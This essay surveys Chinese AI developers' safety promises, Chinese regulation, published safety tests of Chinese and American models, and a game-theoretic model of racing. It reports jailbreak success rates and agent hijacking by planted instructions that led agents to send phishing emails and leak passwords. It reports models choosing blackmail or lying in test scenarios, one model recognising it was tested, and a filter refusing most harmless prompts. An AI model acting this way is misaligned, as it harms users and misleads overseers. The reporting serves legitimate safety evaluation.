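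## What Chinese developers have promised on safety

Chinese developers have a mixed record on slowing themselves down, although supporters of the competition argument assume they will not do so at all. Most of the leading Chinese companies have signed a safety promise since 2024, and in August 2026 one of them held back a model's weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. But these promises are all voluntary, and Chinese companies publish much less than the leading American ones about whether they keep them.

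### The promises

| Date | Promise | Chinese signatories or authors | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit | Zhipu; MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments, AI Industry Alliance of China | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud unit, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu | Set up a safety team, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose limits, do safety research |
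| July 2025 | Expanded version of the December 2024 commitments | Disputed | The same, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A process for monitoring and managing severe risks, which other developers are free to ignore |
| December 2025 | Pledge with Beijing's consumer association | Eight platforms, including Meituan, JD.com and Douyin | Use AI responsibly toward consumers |

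The Seoul terms are the strictest. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. If it can't bring the risks below a threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government stressed in its announcement that companies from China had accepted this condition. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had done so at the time, although Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organizers had approached others before the summit.

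MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which began three days later.

Far more Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, have specialists attack its models to look for weaknesses before every release or update, and tell the public about its models' limits and risks. It should also set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects.

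None of the six commitments requires a company to hold back a model that exceeds its baseline. The commitments list industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as critical areas for testing, but not weapons or hacking. A developer could arguably keep all six and still publish the weights of a model that it knew could help someone make a biological weapon. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to be overregulating AI, and that red lines could have given that impression.

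He also gives a reason to take the commitments seriously, which is that the same alliance's recommendations and pledge of industry self-discipline from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In China, a voluntary pledge backed by a ministry can lead to regulation.

Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 caused the alarm of July 2026, appears on neither the Seoul list nor the alliance's list of first signatories.

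DeepSeek signed the commitments in December 2024, but its later position is unclear. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, report that it was absent from a second round in July 2025, when a new network of Chinese safety institutes reissued the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A reader commented on the article that the July document was only a plan for follow-up work and that companies had not yet been asked to sign it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, although a company's own account is not strong evidence that it complied.

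The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, comes closest in substance to an American safety framework. The laboratory is state-backed, and its researchers used the framework to evaluate Chinese and foreign models, partly with testing software from the British government's AI institute. Elmgren and colleagues say that Chinese work had until then paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception by AI or the spread of biological weapons. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not required to follow the framework.

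The consumer pledge addresses different problems. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) describes the three-month investigation that preceded it, which raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated hosts and misleading marketing. Meituan signed the pledge, but that doesn't show what the company would do with a dangerous model.

### What Chinese law requires

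Chinese companies also face binding rules. Measures issued in July 2023 require developers to register publicly available chatbots and image generators with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to a licensing regime. California's SB 53 requires no comparable approval.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the registration tests cover politically sensitive content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. Registration also applies to services, not research, and a company can keep building its next model while it waits.

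Since September 2025, Chinese law has also required companies to label AI-generated content. In 2026 the government adopted rules on AI companions, which ban virtual partners for minors and require a parent's consent for users under 14. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it.

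Catastrophic risks appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. A national standards committee, TC260, writes it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and has issued a new version every year since 2024. The second version, from September 2025, put much more emphasis on open-source models and catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it may preview later standards and regulation.

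TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, the same day as Trump's post about guardrails. In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five governing principles, and a long appendix covers the risks of agents. But the committee also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

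Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies. That puts more pressure on companies than a purely voluntary document would, but much less than a rule with a penalty. How hard regulators will press is unknown.

Signals from the top of the government are just as hard to read. President Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, his first known mention of it. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* questions whether this proves he shares the worries of AI safety researchers. A state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control only a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers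 as already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about.

### Promises compared with practice

Zhipu's Seoul promise is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. The company was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but METR's count in December 2025 still included none from China.

Six of the first sixteen signatories, including Zhipu, are missing from METR's list. Two of the six, IBM and Inflection AI, are American, but neither trains frontier models, and every leading American developer that signed has published something.

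The *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows grades for the three Chinese companies, the top-ranked American company and the two American companies that did worst. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

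| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C− | D | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | D+ | F | F | D− | F |
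| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D− |

The Chinese companies score far below Anthropic, but so do Meta and xAI. Zhipu and Alibaba both rank above xAI because of their scores for current harms, a category that includes how a model responds to harmful requests. They also beat Meta in that category. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities before release, all three Chinese companies fail and xAI barely passes.

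None of the three had published a safety framework. The institute says their grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own initiative. It calls leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity". It credits Zhipu with building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

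A published framework can mean little, as xAI's record shows. The company published the one it had promised at Seoul, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta's framework is more detailed, and the company's overall grade rose from D to D+ in half a year. The institute still wants Meta to make its thresholds measurable and let outsiders audit them. It also criticizes the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages employees from speaking out.

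Supporters of the competition argument who say that Chinese developers have no credible safety framework are right, and nearly the same is true of xAI, an American developer.

The index rewards disclosure, and companies decide what to reveal. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu answered its questionnaire, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. Zhipu and xAI scored only 0.23 points apart, less than the step from a D to a D+, so I wouldn't make much of their order. The index also leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, and its evidence predates the most interesting Chinese case.

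### The two weeks before GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced its model GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that the company wanted to add protections first. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu missed the release date it had set and posted the weights on August 28. The accompanying model card has a section on "Emergent Cyber Capability" with the company's own figures, which show the ExploitBench score rising from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

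Zhipu publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had done this before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu used the delay to add systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and to train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are included in the released weights, and users can often undo them.

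Moonshot had taken 11 days to post K3's weights after announcing the model, and it gave no safety reason for the wait. If a gap of that length is normal, Zhipu's caution may have added only a few days. The delay also did not slow work on Zhipu's next model. OpenAI's wait for more safety tests on gpt-oss was not much longer, though.

Zhipu also presented the model as useful to people defending computer systems. On the day of the announcement it opened a disclosure site, and it says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) contrasted American developers slowing releases over security risks with Chinese ones "forging ahead" with models better suited to hacking. Both descriptions are partly true, since Zhipu withheld the weights for two weeks and then released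 them to everyone.

Other signs of change are weaker, because a company can take these steps without publishing a threshold or promising to stop at one. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for hacking and that ByteDance had created a safety department. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Chinese companies can also register for safety assessments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank.

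### What race arguments do with the record

Many American statements about the race leave out the Chinese promises. When Johnson warned that China would overtake a regulated America, he assumed that Chinese developers would continue at full speed. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, bases its argument on what the models can do, so the developers' promises matter little to it. It calls Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" and points to at least seven developers that release capable models with open weights.

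Others think the commitments that Chinese developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek sign will matter only once an American victory is assured. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win", when China would have no better option than to accept limits.

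Signing safety commitments seems to have made little difference to how Chinese developers behave in most cases. DeepSeek signed and got an F, and Zhipu signed at Seoul but published no framework. However, Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul at the start, and it is also the only one known to have delayed a model's weights for safety reasons, which it did with GLM-5.3. Moonshot signed neither document and gave no such explanation when it released K3. Two companies are far too few to show that the promises caused the difference, but GLM-5.3 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that Chinese developers never restrain themselves.

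A second group accepts that China has safety rules but says they are censorship. Good evidence supports this for the binding rules. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI now include political requirements. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to produce politically safe replies to sensitive questions, which suggests that meeting these requirements takes effort. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security, and officials may use such language for political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

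The charge about content does not apply to everything else. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3 over hacking concerns, and TC260 wrote about machines that improve themselves. The charge of propaganda is harder to dismiss, since a promise made for foreign audiences and then ignored would look much like the Seoul record. Testing that charge requires knowing whether companies keep their promises when doing so hurts them and nobody abroad is watching, and outsiders have little information about that.

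The censorship charge also matters less to the competition argument than the people who make it suppose, because checking a chatbot for forbidden political opinions takes staff and time, just as checking it for help with weapons does. Either check slows a developer down, whatever its motive. Anyone who thinks SB 53's paperwork endangers the American lead should also consider how long Chinese registration takes.

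Some people see this record as a reason to expect Chinese developers to match American restraint. In January 2025, Singer wrote of a "surprising consensus" among developers in both countries and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish safety frameworks. Two more signed within days, but neither had published a framework by December 2025.

Research output is even weaker support. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), which summarizes Stanford's AI Index, reports that selected conferences accepted 812 papers on responsible AI from China in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. Such a large swing in one year probably depends a lot on which conferences are counted. Publishing a paper on bias or interpretability also doesn't commit a company to holding back a model.

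The evidence for reciprocity would be stronger if a Chinese developer published its threshold in advance, crossed it, and then accepted a delay long enough to lose customers, with outsiders able to check the tests. Repeated cases would be stronger still. Zhipu gave a reason for its delay and published test scores, but it had no public threshold and judged its own safeguards. The delay began a week after OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra because of the same kind of ability. Zhipu may have been imitating OpenAI, or the two companies may have reached the same problem in the same month.

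### Falling behind, as seen from China

Chinese officials and companies also use the fear of falling behind to argue against safety rules. Abiri finds the same reasoning in the United States and China, where each side cites the other as the rival that won't wait. He argues that this limits how ambitious domestic rules can be and reduces international agreements to declarations of principle. Elmgren and colleagues conclude that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in Chinese policy. The "first priority" in TC260's framework and the softening of the rules on AI companions both fit that conclusion.

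Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people its delegation spoke to blamed American chip controls, arguing that a company short of compute has less of it left for safety testing.

How well a shortage of chips excuses them depends on the cost of safety work, which Americans also dispute. If Scott Alexander's estimate of 1% or 2% is right, the shortage hardly explains an F in risk assessment. If the cost is closer to the 20% that OpenAI reported for its monitoring, the excuse is more believable, but so are American companies' complaints about the burden.

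Wen answered the Chinese worry much as American critics of the race answer the American one. He argued that regulators can match their demands to the level of risk, and that innovation without safety does so much damage that it may not be real progress.

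## What tests of Chinese models show

Outsiders can't see how carefully a Chinese company prepares a release, but they can test the model it releases. Since January 2025, security firms, universities, an American competitor and the American government have measured how often Chinese models help with harmful requests, how easily attackers can turn them against their own users, and how closely they follow the Chinese government's line. The leading American models did better on most of these tests. How much better depends a good deal on which American model the testers chose and whether they ran the Chinese model with its developer's filters.

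### DeepSeek R1 in early 2025

The most quoted result came within days of R1's release. Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran an automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals, and it succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests.

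According to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, OpenAI's o1 failed 26% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed 96% of the time, as Futurism noted, and had two fewer failures than R1. A reader commenting on Cisco's post pointed out that GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, had failed 86% of the time. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. That explanation looks doubtful, because Llama 3.1 did almost as badly and isn't a reasoning model.

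Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, reported in its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output. Companies that sell protection for AI systems gain customers from alarming results. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look for testers with less commercial interest in the results.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by university researchers in Spain. They sent OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 the same 1,260 unsafe prompts, covering 14 subjects from animal abuse to terrorism, and checked by hand every answer that an automated grader had flagged. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

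This tenfold difference is partly due to the setup. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted those as safe answers. They ran R1 on their own server with no such filter. The version of R1 they used was also partly American, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The team had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing program.

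*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 with questions in Chinese and got quite different results. R1 refused only about 68% of risky questions, ten percentage points below the best model in the comparison, an older Qwen. Yet the researchers classed none of its answers as harmful, so a low refusal rate isn't always a safety failure.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes DeepSeek's own safety figures. DeepSeek's service uses a separate filter to review the model's answers. About 10% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter on, similar to o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than 20% were unsafe with it off, similar to GPT-4o. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in these results, but the effect of the filter is believable, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it.

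Anthropic's account is the most worrying and the hardest to check. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company had tested whether DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. He said it "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think the models of early 2025 were dangerous in this way yet, but thought they might be within a year or so. Anthropic published no scores, and Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls at the time.

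### CAISI's comparison of September 2025

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published the broadest comparison, which covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The safety results fall under three headings:

- **Harmful requests.** Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
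- **Hijacking.** An agent that reads email or web pages may find instructions that an attacker has planted there. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow them. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the best American model never did.
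- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI's tests included gpt-oss, whose weights are public like DeepSeek's. The announcement gives no separate safety score for gpt-oss, but if the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests. A company can evidently publish a model's weights and still train it to resist a common jailbreak much better than R1-0528 did.

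The government had an interest in the result. The White House's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". The choice of comparison models also helped the American side. Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. But a different set of American models is unlikely to have closed a gap between 94% and 8%.

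### Bare weights against guarded services

A tester who downloads a Chinese model's weights does not get the filters its developer uses. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

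Someone planning to misuse a model can choose the bare weights, so this comparison is a realistic measure of what that person could get, but a poor measure of how much care each developer takes.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

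Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. The test doesn't show how its safeguards compare with those of the American models, which ran with their filters off.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, gives the clearest evidence of how much the setup matters. He tested K3 first through Moonshot's own service, which filters requests, and then by running the published weights on another company's servers with no filter and with K3's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The table shows two of his tests. One is a fictional scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, and the other gives it an incentive to state something false.

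| Model | Chose blackmail | Stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4% | 94% |
| Kimi K3, bare weights | 22–26% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 85% |

K3 can look safer or more dangerous than GPT-4o, depending on how one runs it. Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, so he can't say how much each contributed. Moonshot's filter also blocked many harmless questions. On Moonshot's service, K3 rejected 70% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 4% on the bare weights.

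In most of the blackmail transcripts from Moonshot's service, K3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Even when the setup is the same, a fixed list of prompts can make a model with weak safeguards look safe. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score of Agarwal's four models on a standard set of hostile prompts, and Claude had the worst. But in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI team sent V4 Pro requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One was a jailbreak that had been circulating since the previous DeepSeek model. Because the team used DeepSeek's own service,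 the missing filter can't explain the failure. The team tested no American models, and CAISI's evaluation of V4 doesn't provide that comparison because it covered only capability and cost.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron, and with the closed Claude Opus 4.8. The testers first ran standard safety benchmarks. Then an AI agent invented new attacks on each model and adapted them when they failed.

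| Model | Standard benchmarks (0–100, higher is safer) | Adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, American) | 95 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open, Chinese) | 94 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open, American) | 94 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open, Chinese) | 79 | 40 of 63 |

The samples are too small to separate Kimi from Nemotron. Both did far worse than Claude, so in this study being open mattered more than being Chinese. DeepSeek did worse than either. The study has conflicts of interest, since Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for it and the testers used Claude to help run the tests and write the results. The testers suspect that Anthropic's filters explain much of Claude's advantage but didn't test this.

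### Political answers and the language of the question

The results of censorship tests depend heavily on language. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Even on these questions, which CAISI chose for their political sensitivity, an English-speaking user would see such narratives in only about one in twenty answers.

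In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its list of questions since September, so these rates can't be compared with V3.1's.

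In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused the China version substantially more often. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. This matches earlier findings about Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but delete posts that could bring people together.

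Because the model and setup stay the same, missing filters and differences in general caution can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues also tested the cruder claim that Chinese models are stricter about politics than American ones. The gap was 18 percentage points, but nearly a quarter of the possible ways to shuffle the country labels among the eight models gave a gap at least that big. The gap disappeared when the researchers dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models.

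Political refusals can also inflate a safety score. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, Chinese models refused 95% to almost 100% of the prompts they were supposed to refuse, and American models refused 40% to 50%. But some of those prompts concern topics that are sensitive only in a particular region. When the models were attacked, GPT-5.4 resisted every time, Claude 90% of the time, and several Chinese models between 40% and 70% of the time.

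### What follows for the competition

American officials have used these findings to argue that China must not lead. Lutnick said CAISI's September report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The House Select Committee on the CCP accused DeepSeek of covertly shaping its answers to match Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Their claims of censorship are well supported, especially for answers in Chinese.

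It is less clear that an American lead prevents the harm. CAISI found the best American models ahead on almost every benchmark, but in the same report it noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Many people presumably adopted them because they were free to download.

The risk of misuse depends on how capable a model is, whichever country is ahead. If a poorly guarded Chinese model becomes good enough to help someone make a weapon eight months after an American one did, governments will have had some time to prepare, but they will still face the danger. The tests also give little reason to treat Chinese developers as a single group, since GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks that had routinely defeated DeepSeek's models nine months earlier.

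The findings are hard to use as an argument for removing American safeguards, since anyone who says that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because Chinese models are poorly guarded has accepted that safeguards matter. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", but he suggested that American companies might spend six months of a two-year lead making their own systems safe.

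Critics of the race can cite the same numbers as evidence of what happens when developers drop safeguards. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's own tests, in which turning off one filter roughly doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Agarwal's results also support this, with the caveat about the reasoning setting. The comparison with American policy is weaker, because DeepSeek isn't known to have had strong safeguards and then removed them. American companies also built their filters before any state law required a safety framework, so repealing SB 53 wouldn't by itself remove Claude's.

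Critics also claim that open release spreads the risk no matter who leads. Llama's 96% and Nemotron's results support this. CAISI, which is not a critic of the race, says that the safeguards of an open-weight model can be circumvented no matter how well they resist jailbreaks. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that guardrails were easy to remove from R1, and also from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which are closed models that their developers let customers retrain. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can stop offering that service.

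Who leads does matter, though. While the leading models are closed, the newest dangerous abilities stay behind filters until an open model catches up. If the leader published its weights, those abilities would be available without filters from the first day. Nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly don't, which is a better reason to worry about a Chinese lead than any of the test scores. That reason depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish once they are ahead. Amodei doubts that they would, because companies that start with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit, and Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed.

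## Whether restraint by one side changes what the other does

Supporters of the competition argument are guessing that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would continue at full speed or hurry to overtake them. Zhipu's two-week delay suggests that this isn't always so, but one case can't settle the question. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of how competing developers behave.

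### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

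Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so that is also the most it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead, Δ, is larger than e.

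| Capability lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

A large lead lets the winner be careful, and a tie leaves it no room for precautions at all.

By the same formulas, a leader that is more careful than its lead allows can raise the risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader would normally choose a safety of 0.4. If it chooses 0.7 instead, the second team can win with a safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. Supporters of the competition argument fear this result, but it applies only to caution beyond Δ/e. A leader that chose less than 0.4 would add risk without needing to, so the model supports the lead-limit version of the argument but not the no-safeguards version.

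In the model, restraint by the leader can also lower the risk. If the leader firmly committed itself to complete safety, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40%, because a follower has less reason to cut corners when the leader is slow. The leader would lose the race, though, and the result depends on the numbers. At an enmity of 0.5, the same commitment would double the risk from 20% to 40%.

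Armstrong and colleagues' own surprise concerns information. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
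| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the race model, a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions, while a team with no information about the race has less to gain from a small cut. American and Chinese developers are closest to the case where teams know each other's progress, since testers score each new AI model within days. Some uncertainty remains, because estimates of the gap between the two countries range from weeks to nine months. Extra teams also add risk in most versions of the race model, which matters because several companies in each country are racing one another as well as the other country.

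### Where the model may not fit two countries

In the model, the first team to build the AI takes the only prize. Critics who think the race has no finish line would reject this assumption. If advantages build up gradually, a team that delays by a month loses roughly a month's worth of advantage, and the second team has much less reason to risk everything to overtake the leader.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a Chinese developer that comes second can still publish a dangerous open-weight model months later, so neither the leader's caution nor its victory removes the risk.

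Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety only slows a team down and that no team's capability depends on another's. But OpenAI lost two weeks in the summer of 2026 because it had too few safeguards, and Chinese developers learn from American models. A follower that copies the leader's models slows down when the leader does, so it can't take full advantage of the leader's caution.

The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could model the race as a process over time. American and Chinese companies release AI models every few months, and each can see whether the other delayed its last release. Because they choose repeatedly, each side can reward the other's restraint, but it can also punish the other.

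Nobody has measured enmity (e), meaning how much worse Washington considers a safe Chinese success than a safe American one, or how Beijing compares the two. Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory imply a value close to 1 for Washington. Armstrong and colleagues consider enmity one of the few things in the model that people can work on, by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

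### Whether China is racing for the same thing

A high e is most plausible if both countries want the same prize. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a view common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins and uses the advantage strategically. AGI here means AI that can do almost anything people can.

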